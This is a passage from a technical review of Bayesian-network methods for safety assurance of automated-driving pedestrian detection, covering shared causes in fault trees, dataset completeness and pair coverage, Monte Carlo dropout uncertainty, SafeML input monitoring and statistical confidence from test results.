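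The conversion from fault tree to network is therefore sound if engineers draw every shared condition once and connect it to everything it affects. In the hazard analysis above, the car's speed affects detection, braking and collision. Copying speed from three branches of a tree as three separate nodes would lose that connection. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) makes the same correction to fault trees that share components. Once the analysis fixes the states of the shared components, the remaining probabilities are independent.

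The importance of the shared cause varies between systems. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) modelled a perception system with two sensors, first as a fault tree and then as a network. Object size and occlusion (something hiding part of the object) affect the first sensor, and traffic density and distance affect the second. The network adds arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion, so dense traffic can impair both sensors. The probabilities are illustrative and do not come from a real system.

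With their tables, both sensors miss an object about 6 per cent more often than they would if the misses were independent. The error is far smaller than in the fog example because traffic density has little effect on the first sensor. The ranking of the conditions changes much more. Occlusion ranks third of the four in the fault tree but first in the network by Birnbaum importance, which measures how strongly the final failure responds to a small change in one cause.

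However, part of occlusion's apparent importance is due to traffic. When an object is not occluded, the system misses it 2.49 times less often than average, partly because unoccluded objects are more common in light traffic. If engineers could remove occlusion without changing the traffic, misses would fall by a factor of only 1.97. A team choosing where to improve a car park therefore needs to calculate the effect of an intervention, which is a different calculation from conditioning on an observation.

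Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, converted a fault tree for failed object detection in a similar way, taking the numbers from a lidar-based detector called PointPillars, the KITTI driving dataset, published studies and expert judgement. Dai gave weather and occlusion four states each and added arrows from both to the failure to detect objects. The thesis names environmental interference as a possible cause of both camera and lidar errors, which meet at an AND gate, but it describes no arrow from weather to either. The fog problem may therefore remain at the one point in the tree where redundancy protects the car.

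When Dai entered a detection failure as an observation, the probability of occlusion rose from 49.5 to 58.7 per cent and that of adverse weather from 37.8 to 45.8 per cent. The thesis concludes that these two contribute most to detection failures, but both were already common before the observation. The probability of a limitation in the sensor-fusion algorithm, which combines the camera and lidar data, rose by a third, from 18.0 to 23.9 per cent, compared with about a fifth for the other two. By Bayes' theorem, these are also the proportions by which each factor, when present, raises the probability of failure. The fusion limitation is therefore rarer than the other two but raises the probability of failure more when it occurs.

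Operating conditions can also depend on each other. Wiesbrock gives the example of storms and lightning, which can occur separately but often come together and then do more damage. Risk models often leave out such links because they are probabilistic rather than logical. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers enter how common each condition is and describe the dependencies as functions, and an algorithm calculates the full network from these. Experts don't have to fill in every row of every probability table, and the tables can be recalculated when a condition changes.

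### Looking for conditions the experts missed

A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore treats fault trees and event trees as a source of initial indications of risk early in development. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) criticises building a safety model once and leaving it fixed, because roads and traffic change and may include conditions that no expert expected.

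Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tested a Bayesian network against data to look for such gaps. Experts drew the first version, in which missed detections depended on occlusion, reflection and truncation (part of an object lying outside the sensor's view). Weather acted through road conditions and light. The data came from four lidars on the roof of a car driven mostly on European motorways, and a neural network detected the surrounding vehicles.

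Adee and colleagues filled the tables by counting outcomes in 80 per cent of the data. Each entry is the number of times an outcome occurred under a given combination of conditions, divided by the number of times that combination occurred. If 300 of 1,000 largely hidden vehicles went undetected, for example, the entry would be 0.3.

They tested the network on the remaining 20 per cent. For each object, they looked up the network's probability for the observed outcome, then calculated what share of the training objects had outcomes at least as improbable. They counted the object as unusual if that share was 5 per cent or less. If more than 5 per cent of the objects in a scene were unusual, the experts examined the scene for a cause missing from the network.

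For missed detections, the experts examined 62 scenes and saw a possible new cause in 33 of them. They could find no explanation for the other 29 and accepted them as chance. Adee and colleagues then added candidate causes for which they had labelled data and counted the flagged scenes again:

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed detections | −24.5% | Accepted |
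| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) affects missed detections | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban setting affects missed detections | −4.2% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density therefore entered the network as a shared cause of occlusion and missed detections, like fog in the example above. This is better support for an arrow than an expert's opinion alone, although the method has no threshold for how large a fall must be. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that an unmodelled third factor could explain the effect of traffic density on missed detections. The result for the driving setting was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 motorway points and only 863 urban ones.

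That imbalance is a serious obstacle to reusing the results for automated valet parking. Developers can learn little from motorway data on vehicles about pedestrians who step out between parked cars, so they would have to collect and label their own data. The test also works only for conditions that appear in the data. Adee and colleagues' experts suspected that cars loaded on trailers caused some of the unusual scenes, but nobody had labelled them, so this condition could not be tested as a node. If every recorded drive in a car park took place in dry weather, the test could not show that rain matters.

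## Nodes for evidence about data

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a network of four nodes to measure confidence in the data solution, Sn8.1. The network deals with one property of the data, completeness, which is how far the dataset covers the scenarios relevant to the safety goals. For example, a dataset has a gap if the team has never recorded its car park in the rain. Sn8.1 has to show that such gaps are small enough not to matter.

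| Node | What it represents | Source of its table |
|---|---|---|
| DataMetric | How well the dataset covers the relevant scenarios | A measured score, m |
| OddSuff | Whether operating conditions are good enough for the detector | Experts |
| OddFC | Not defined | Experts |
| DataComp | Whether the dataset is complete | Experts |

The network is meant to calculate completeness, so DataComp is most naturally its output and the other nodes its inputs. OddSuff is the ODD sufficiency node from the hazard analysis. The paper doesn't define OddFC, which might stand for "feature coverage" or "full coverage" of the ODD, and an expert can't estimate probabilities for an undefined variable. The paper also gives no states, cut-offs or probabilities for the four nodes. Operational data can later refine the three expert tables, but it isn't clear what operational observations would show whether the dataset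 had been complete.

DataMetric is therefore the only node that starts from a measurement, and much depends on whether m measures the right thing.

### A share of the dataset

The score is the number of times relevant scenarios occur in the dataset, divided by the total number of samples:

m = n(occurrences) / n(total)

Suppose the relevant scenario is a pedestrian partly hidden by a parked car. A dataset of 10,000 images includes 9,000 video frames of the same person behind the same car on one sunny afternoon, so it scores 0.9. Another dataset of the same size has 1,000 images of hidden pedestrians, taken in every kind of weather and at every hour of the day. It scores only 0.1, although a detector could learn far more from it about hidden pedestrians.

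If the team added 10,000 pictures of empty parking bays to the sunny-afternoon dataset, m would halve to 0.45, even though the dataset would still contain all the same pedestrians. The formula measures the fraction of the dataset that is relevant. It doesn't measure completeness, which depends on how much of the relevant variety the dataset covers.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance attribute m to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018), but that paper defines a different measure, which largely avoids the problem.

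### Covering pairs of conditions

Nobody can collect images for every combination of driving conditions. With 20 conditions that have three values each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Cheng and colleagues therefore look at only k conditions at a time and call the result k-projection coverage. For k = 2, engineers take two conditions, such as weather and light, and check whether the dataset contains every pair of their values, such as fog at night. They repeat this for every two conditions. The 20 conditions have only 1,710 such pairs of values. (For k = 3 the paper gives 10,260 triples, but there are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions and 27 combinations for each, which makes 30,780.)

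In the simplest version, where one image is enough for each pair,

pair coverage = pairs of values in the dataset / possible pairs of values

Take a car park with three kinds of weather, three light levels and two road types, an aisle and a ramp. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 full combinations. The number of pairs is 3 × 3 for weather and light, 3 × 2 for weather and road, and 3 × 2 for light and road, or 21 in all. That is more than 18, but each image covers three pairs at once, so nine well-chosen combinations cover all 21:

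| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Aisle | Ramp | Aisle |
| Rain | Ramp | Aisle | Aisle |
| Fog | Aisle | Aisle | Ramp |

Both road types appear in every row and every column. Covering every pair takes at least nine combinations, because there are nine pairs of weather and light and each image can show only one of them. The 9,000 frames from the sunny afternoon cover three of the 21 pairs, so they score 0.14, and adding more frames with the same weather, light and road type would not raise the score.

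Engineers can also require several images for each pair. They give each value a weight and multiply a pair's two weights to get the number of images it needs. If fog has a weight of 10 and night has a weight of 5, the dataset needs 50 images of fog at night, and extra images don't raise the score. Near-copies count toward the 50, however, so 50 frames from one video would be enough. Counting separate recordings instead of images would prevent this.

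Rules can remove impossible combinations. If the only ramp is indoors, rain and fog never reach it, which leaves 19 possible pairs. Full coverage then takes ten combinations, because the dataset must include a clear-weather image of the ramp at each light level and a clear-weather image of the aisle.

A dataset can have full pair coverage and still lack some combinations of three conditions. The nine combinations in the table score 1.0 but leave out the other nine, including a ramp in the rain at night. If the detector fails only when all three occur together, the score will not show that the dataset lacks this case. Cheng and colleagues accept that checking pairs or triples gives less confidence than full coverage. In their demonstration, five existing images and six synthetic ones reached full pair coverage of six road conditions, although 72 combinations were possible. Eleven images are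 too few to train a detector, so a high score with weights of 1 can rule out only the crudest gaps.

According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency anticipates in its guidance that pairwise coverage will be used as evidence of completeness. But existing guidance doesn't settle how to quantify completeness or which metrics are adequate, so developers still have to decide how much coverage is enough.

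### From a score to a probability

A confidence network needs a table that turns the score into a probability that the data are complete. Suppose a team calls a score below 0.70 low and a score of at least 0.90 high, with medium in between. Its experts put the probability of completeness at 0.1 for a low score, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.9 for a high one, with the other inputs held fixed (all these values are invented). Here are the results for the car park's 21 pairs, along with those for a team that lets "high" begin at 0.85:

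| Pairs covered | Score | Probability complete, "high" from 0.90 | Probability complete, "high" from 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 17 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With 18 pairs covered, lowering the cut-off raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 without any new images. Under the stricter cut-off, covering one more pair has the same effect, even if the two still missing are the most dangerous. The choice of score matters even more, since the 9,000 near-identical frames would give a probability of 0.9 if the team used m, but 0.1 if it used pair coverage.

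A team could avoid the jumps by giving DataMetric two states, good and bad, and using the score as the probability of the good state. If completeness has probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one, its overall probability is 0.79 with 18 pairs covered and 0.82 with 19. This method treats the share of pairs covered as the probability that coverage is good enough, but there is no particular reason the two should be equal.

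The experts also need to know what "complete" means. A dataset with three missing pairs is incomplete in the strict sense, so a 0.5 probability that it is complete makes sense only if "complete" means that the remaining gaps don't matter for safety.

OddSuff also lets the weather change the probability of DataComp, although a dataset doesn't become less complete when it starts to rain. This is reasonable only if DataComp means "complete enough for the present conditions". A coverage score could express that directly. Suppose the three missing pairs are rain at dusk, rain at night and rain on the ramp. Five of the 21 pairs involve rain and the dataset covers two of them, so its coverage is 0.4 in rain and 1.0 in clear weather, compared with 0.86 overall. Using the score for the current weather would lower confidence when it rains, for a reason that an assessor could check.

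### Relevance, balance and accuracy

Completeness is one of four properties that *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to consider for their data. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give each property a separate goal and a separate solution in the safety argument. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance think their network could extend to the other three in the same way, but they don't build those nodes. Each would need its own measurement, for example:

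| Property | Requirement | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the place and equipment of use | Share of images from comparable cameras and car parks |
| Completeness | The data cover the conditions of use | Pair coverage |
| Balance | Each class and condition has enough samples | Distance from a target distribution |
| Accuracy | Labels and other added information are correct | Label error rate in a rechecked sample |

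The AMLAS guidance bases its treatment of data completeness on combinations of all the relevant features. In its example, a detector for 43 road signs must work in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations (but only 1,107 pairs). Most practical systems can't cover every combination, so under the guidance developers should identify the gaps and explain why they are not a problem. A network that receives only a score loses those explanations, so the assessor still needs the list of gaps and explanations.

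Making a dataset more complete can make it less relevant. In their road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* notes that synthetic data can reduce labelling errors but may not match the real environment closely enough. If a parking team filled its gaps with simulated rain, a network with only a completeness node would show an improvement but would not represent the new doubt about relevance.

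Balance needs a decision about the target. Paterson and colleagues ask for equal numbers of each road sign. Representativeness, a related property, usually means that conditions occur in the data about as often as they do in reality. Stefani and colleagues measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the target distribution P and the dataset's distribution Q are identical and grows as they move apart:

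D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Under the proposed rules of thumb, a value below 0.05 is strong evidence of representativeness, one from 0.15 to 0.30 is a reason for targeted sampling or other mitigation, and one of 0.50 or more is a threat to the claim. These thresholds are not regulatory limits.

Suppose the car park has clear weather 70 per cent of the time, rain 20 per cent and fog 10 per cent. A dataset divided equally among the three has a divergence of about 0.297, close to the range that Stefani and colleagues label "poor". One with 80 per cent clear weather, 15 per cent rain and 5 per cent fog has a divergence of 0.033, which counts as "excellent" even though its share of fog is half that of the car park. The equal division may well be better for training a pedestrian detector, because the detector most needs examples of fog. Anyone defining a single node for "balance" would therefore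 have to specify whether the target is equal division or the car park's actual weather.

The real frequencies are uncertain too, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) calculate a range instead of a single value in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. In their numerical example, 1,600 synthetic scenarios deliberately include too much bad weather and night driving, yet the calculated mismatch with real driving is only 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The reported values are consistent with a calculation that also uses the same 1,600 scenarios as the observations of real driving. If so, the match would be close whether or not the scenarios were representative, so it is no evidence that they are. A parking team should take its weather frequencies from a source other than the dataset it is assessing.

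Data accuracy mostly concerns labels. If a detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, the people labelling the images need a rule for which point on the body counts as the position. The AMLAS guidance suggests the point closest to the roadway. It also cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

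*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls for a quantified label error as evidence of accuracy. But a single overall rate can be misleading, because labelling errors may fall mainly on certain classes. Suppose 10,000 labelled pedestrians include 200 errors, or 2 per cent. If 1,000 of the pedestrians are mostly hidden and account for 110 of the errors, the rate is 11 per cent for them and 1 per cent for everyone else. For valet parking, the accuracy node should use the 11 per cent rate.

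### Independence of the test data

None of the four measurements shows whether the test data are independent of the training data. The AMLAS guidance addresses independence through the development process. It uses separate datasets for development, internal testing and final verification, and requires that developers have no information about the verification data. Abbaspour and colleagues ask for a policy for splitting the data and an analysis of any overlap.

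If a team splits video frames randomly between the training and test sets, most test images will have a near-copy in the training set, and the detector can do well by recognising scenes it has already seen. Assigning each whole recording to one set prevents this overlap, and reserving some car parks for testing is stricter still. An independence node could use the share of test images that come from recordings also used for training, which should be zero.

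This node would have to compare the training data with the test data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance evaluate them separately, with the same network structure for each, so both could score highly even if one were largely a copy of the other.

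## Nodes for evidence about the model

The model solution, Sn9.1, has to show that the detector's network is correct and robust. To measure confidence in Sn9.1, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance add a node, BnModelUnc, to those for data completeness and ODD sufficiency. It represents the uncertainty in the detector's predictions, which they estimate with Monte Carlo dropout. They give the node no states, threshold or probability table. They also describe the result as "model robustness", which is a different property from predictive uncertainty.

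### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which discourages units from relying too heavily on each other. Normally, all units are active when the trained network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on during prediction. The same image then passes through the network many times with different units off, so the outputs vary. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty.

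For a single output, such as the distance to a pedestrian, T passes give the values y₁ to y_T, and

mean = (y₁ + … + y_T) / T

variance = 1/τ + (y₁² + … + y_T²) / T − mean²

The constant 1/τ allows for noise in the data, and the rest is the ordinary variance of the outputs. If five passes put a pedestrian at 8, 10, 10, 11 and 11 m, the mean is 10 m and the variance is 1.2 plus the constant.

A neural network's own scores are a poor substitute for this. Gal and Ghahramani note that a classifier can give a class a score close to 1 for an input far from anything in its training data. They tested their method on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii by asking networks to predict values well beyond the training period. An ordinary network predicted an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty. Leaving dropout on still produced an absurd prediction, but the wide spread of predictions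 showed that it was uncertain.

The size of the spread also depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer chooses. Take a unit that adds up the inputs a₁ to aₙ. If dropout removes each input with probability d, and the software scales up the remaining inputs to compensate, the variance of the sum is

(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × d / (1 − d)

Raising d from 0.1 to 0.3 with the same weights multiplies this variance by 3.9, so the spread roughly doubles. The formula has no term for how many training images resembled the current one. The spread may still grow on unfamiliar images, because the inputs a₁ to aₙ change, but it is not guaranteed to.

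### Does the spread follow the error?

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the spread of dropout predictions grows where training data is missing. They trained small networks on points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods became less certain in the gap, as they should, but the dropout spread stayed about the same. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors in the region without data, again with no increase in spread.

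These were toy problems, so a pedestrian detector might behave differently. Pooling several dropout networks trained from different random starting points did widen the spread in the gap, but it took several times as much training. The likely reason, given by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, is that dropout produces variations on one trained solution, while separately trained networks can arrive at quite different ones.

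Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested real object detectors. To use the method, they had to insert dropout into each detector and train it further. They then compared results on ordinary photographs with results on images showing various weather conditions. They measured accuracy as mean average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 1, and uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when the averaged scores are all 0 or 1 and rises as they become less decisive.

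| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, weather images | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.168 | −38% | +38% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.413 | −17% | +9% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.393 | −12% | +0.6% |

RT-DETRx lost an eighth of its accuracy while its uncertainty barely changed. It was also more accurate on paintings than on weather images, yet its entropy was higher on the paintings. A confidence network that relied on this entropy would barely reflect the effect of the weather. The results are less direct evidence against the spread between passes, because the entropy of their average also includes uncertainty that all the passes share.

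Faster R-CNN's uncertainty responded best to the weather, but its confidence was the least accurate on ordinary images. Müller and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups detections by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. The error was 0.213 for Faster R-CNN, 0.088 for RT-DETRx and 0.060 for YOLOv8x. Detections with a confidence of 0.90 that were correct only 69 per cent of the time would have a gap of 0.21.

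*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) compared dropout with the detectors' unadjusted scores on driving scenes. Dropout raised the calibration error slightly, from 8.6 to 9.5 per cent for a camera-based detector and from 15.5 to 16.5 per cent for a lidar-based one. Separately trained networks did no better than the unadjusted scores. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the step that combines the passes. Six passes produce six sets of boxes, and the software has to decide which boxes belong to the same object. In crowded scenes, it merged neighbouring objects.

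It also discarded any object that appeared in only one of the six passes. Those are the detections with the most disagreement, and in a car park one of them could be a real pedestrian.

Adjusting the scores after training worked much better under normal conditions. The best standard method reduced the errors to 3.0 and 1.9 per cent, but they rose to 7.4 and 7.1 per cent when Beemelmanns and colleagues artificially corrupted the sensor data. A table filled in using data from normal driving would be less accurate in harder conditions.

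### From a spread to a probability

Monte Carlo dropout gives a number for each detection, but a Bayesian network needs states and probabilities. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not explain how to convert one into the other. One solution is to choose a threshold and check it on a validation set of labelled images held out from training.

Suppose a team has 1,000 such images with one pedestrian in each, and runs every image 20 times (all the numbers in this example are invented). For each pass, it records the score of the box at the pedestrian's position, or 0 if there is no box. The standard deviation of the 20 scores is the spread. The team then counts how often the detector, using the average of the passes, finds the pedestrian:

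| Threshold for "low" spread | Found, low spread | Found, high spread | Found, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 784 of 800 (98%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 93.4% |
| 0.05 | 594 of 600 (99%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 93.4% |

With the threshold at 0.10, BnModelUnc is "low" with probability 0.8. A child node for correct detection gets 0.98 in the row for low spread and 0.75 in the row for high spread. Before the car sees an image, the probability of a correct detection is

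0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.934

This is the share of pedestrians found in the validation set. During a drive, the software enters the current state of BnModelUnc, and the probability becomes 0.98 or 0.75.

The share of low-spread images is also the wrong measure of confidence in the model, because it changes with the threshold. It would be 0.8 with one threshold and 0.6 with the other for the same detector. The 0.934 doesn't depend on the threshold, but it describes the detector's performance and is not yet a confidence in Sn9.1.

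The rates in the table can also hide differences between conditions. Suppose 50 of the 800 low-spread images show rain at night, and the detector found the pedestrian in only 40 of them. Given a low spread, the probability of a correct detection is then 0.80 in rain at night and 744/750, or 0.99, in the other images. This is a good reason to connect BnModelUnc with ODD sufficiency and data completeness, as long as the table gives less weight to a low spread in conditions that the training data hardly cover.

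Fifty images are not many for estimating a probability, and real data are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a test set, Foggy Driving, with 101 real images. The project investigates a different threshold, the score above which a detector reports an object, and sets it separately for each weather condition, with an upper limit on the expected share of missed objects. Such guarantees usually require new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Gillis and Trappenberg make that point about conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate.

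The 16 pedestrians missed at low spread are the most worrying cases. If the detector misses someone in all 20 passes, the scores and their spread are all 0, which the team would record as low uncertainty. On the road, nobody has labelled the pedestrian's position, so there would be no box for which to calculate a spread. BnModelUnc would therefore give no warning of an error that the emergency brake cannot correct.

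### Uncertainty and robustness

A robust detector keeps working when its input changes, for example when fog forms or dirt covers part of the lens. Monte Carlo dropout does not test this, because it varies the network and keeps the image fixed. A detector could find a pedestrian in every dropout pass and still miss the same person after a slight blur. Calling BnModelUnc a robustness node would therefore imply that the detector has a property nobody has tested.

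Passes can also agree on a wrong answer. In an example from *Position* (2025), a set of networks made the same systematic error in one region, and because they agreed, the estimated uncertainty from lack of knowledge stayed low there. *Position* argues that Monte Carlo dropout also introduces systematic errors, because dropout restricts what the network can learn. If the parking detector relied on leg features like those Burton and colleagues found, all the passes could miss the same person behind a parked car.

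Evidence of robustness has to come from changed inputs. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Accuracy fell by as much as 62.9 per cent at night. They summarise each detector with a Weather Robustness Index:

index = average accuracy in the four adverse conditions / accuracy in clear weather

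They call a value of at least 0.90 highly robust and one below 0.70 weak. DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored lowest, at 0.686.

This index would be a poor input for a safety node without further detail. A detector that keeps 95 per cent of its clear-weather accuracy in fog, rain and snow but only 40 per cent at night scores 0.81, which counts as "moderately robust". An inaccurate detector can also score well. For example, an accuracy of 0.30 in clear weather and 0.27 in the other conditions gives 0.90. The clear and adverse images also come from different datasets, so differences in cameras and locations may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

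A node for the parking detector's robustness would need results for pedestrians alone, reported separately for each condition in the ODD, and an absolute limit on the share of pedestrians missed. Pairs of images of the same scene with and without added fog would isolate the effect of the fog. Real foggy images would show whether the artificial fog was realistic enough. BnModelUnc could stay in the network as a separate node for uncertainty about the current image.

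### SafeML

Another approach, SafeML, measures how far the input has moved from the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a Bayesian network for platooning, in which automated vehicles closely follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. In the paper's simulation, a neural network reads speed-limit signs, and misreading one could lead a vehicle to drive too fast.

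Once the neural network has classified a sign, SafeML compares the image with the training images of the predicted class. It does this separately for red, green and blue, using the Wasserstein distance W, which is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. If an image has the same distribution as the training data except that every value is 0.2 lower, for example, the distance is 0.2. SafeML then draws B random samples and calculates

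p = (number of samples with W(sample, training data) ≥ W(image, training data)) / B

A small p means the image is unusually far from the training data. The final decision formula flags the image if p is 0.01 or less for any colour. The accompanying text first says all three colours must deviate, then that one is enough. If the three tests were independent, the formula would flag about 3 per cent of ordinary images.

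The flag and the predicted sign enter the Bayesian network together with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor readings. The final node has six states, from S0 (fully safe) to S5 (critical machine-learning failure). S5 tells the vehicle to fall back on a simpler form of cruise control. Giving this failure its own state helps engineers distinguish a misread sign from a faulty distance sensor. Here are the results, in per cent:

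| SafeML flag | Speed | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Within limit | 42.5 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 15.1 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| No | Over limit | 10.2 | 9.0 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 24.6 | 4.0 |
| Yes | Within limit | 2.4 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 21.7 | 54.1 |
| Yes | Over limit | 3.0 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 17.6 | 22.8 | 42.5 |

With a flag, S5 becomes the most likely state even if speed and distance look normal. The network is designed to behave this way, and could not do so without the SafeML node. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list 16 test cases, but these contain only the four distributions above. The cases therefore show how the network's tables respond to two yes-or-no inputs, and the 54.1 per cent is not a measured rate of misread signs.

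In the last two rows, the combined probability of the three most serious states, S3 to S5, falls from 88.3 to 82.9 per cent when a flagged vehicle exceeds the limit, so speeding makes the vehicle look slightly safer. A team could catch such errors by worsening one input at a time and checking that the risk never falls.

There is little evidence for the flag itself. Arshadizadeh and colleagues give detailed distances for two misread signs, a 70 km/h sign read as 60 and an 80 km/h sign read as 120. SafeML flagged both, with p = 0.0000 for every colour. But a single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than a whole class of training images, so a correctly read sign might look unusual too. In two of the eight flagged cases they report, the neural network had read the sign correctly.

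They mostly tested misread signs, so their results don't provide a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving. That rate matters a great deal. Suppose the neural network misreads 2 per cent of signs, and SafeML flags 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the correctly read ones (again, invented values). The probability that a flagged sign is misread is then

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.16

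To build a usable failure node, the team would have to measure both flag rates on a realistic mixture of images. The p-value cannot replace them because it measures how unusual an image is, not how likely the neural network is to be wrong.

SafeML would also need changes before it could monitor a pedestrian detector. It compares an image with the training examples of the predicted class, but a missed pedestrian has no predicted class. Comparing whole camera images would avoid this problem and might detect fog or failing light. It would probably not detect a person half hidden behind a parked car in good light, because the person hardly changes the image's overall colours.

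## Nodes for evidence from tests

The test solution, Sn11.1, has to show that the finished detector gives correct outputs and runs reliably on the car's own hardware. To measure confidence in it, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance extend their network again. They calculate the final confidence from BnModelUnc, the node for uncertainty in the detector's predictions, and a measure of testing adequacy. The test dataset has its own copy of the data nodes, with different probabilities.

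The tests compare each output with the ground truth, which is the correct answer according to the labels. The comparison uses a distance such as Jaccard, Hamming, Manhattan or Euclidean, depending on the type of data. For boxes around pedestrians, the Jaccard distance is a natural choice:

distance = 1 − (area where the boxes overlap / total area the two boxes cover)

Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap on 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the distance is 1 − 3,000/5,000 = 0.4. The distance is 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian.

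The distance does not reflect how dangerous an error is. A box whose top and sides are correct but whose bottom edge is 40 pixels too high also has a distance of 0.4. If the car's software uses the bottom edge to estimate how far away a pedestrian is, this error makes the pedestrian seem farther away than they are, while the sideways shift would matter much less.

The paper does not specify a maximum distance for a pass, the number of tests, the number of failures permitted, or the probabilities for the tables. It also does not make clear what "testing adequacy" means. If the detector failed a thorough set of tests, the testing would be adequate, but the results would be evidence against the detector. A usable network therefore needs separate nodes for the quality of the tests and their outcome.

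### From test results to a probability

Suppose each test has the same unknown probability p of ending in a failure. A Beta distribution can describe what the engineers believe about p. It has two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like a failures and b passes that the engineers have already seen. After k failures in n tests, Bayes' theorem gives a simple update, known as the Beta-Bernoulli model:

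Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

The estimate of p is the mean of the new distribution, (a + k) / (a + b + n). With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every value of p from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely. If the detector then passes all n tests, the probability that p lies below a limit L is

P(p < L | n passes) = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 is only 0.63. Reaching a confidence of 0.95 takes 2,994 tests if none fail, or about 4,740 if one does. A node for this claim could take its probability directly from this calculation.

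Classical statistics requires almost the same number of tests, 2,995, but its 95 per cent confidence has a different meaning. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that classical confidence describes the tests. If the failure probability were above the limit, the detector would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. A Bayesian network needs the probability that the claim is true, so the classical figure cannot go into it unchanged.

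### What the calculation assumes

The tests have to be representative of the car's use. Take the earlier mix of 70 per cent clear weather, 20 per cent rain and 10 per cent fog, and suppose the failure probabilities are 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.01 (invented values). The overall failure probability is

0.7 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00155

This is above the limit of 0.001. If 98 per cent of the test images show clear weather, 1 per cent show rain and 1 per cent show fog, the failure probability in the tests is only 0.0006. More tests with the same mixture would increase confidence in a false claim.

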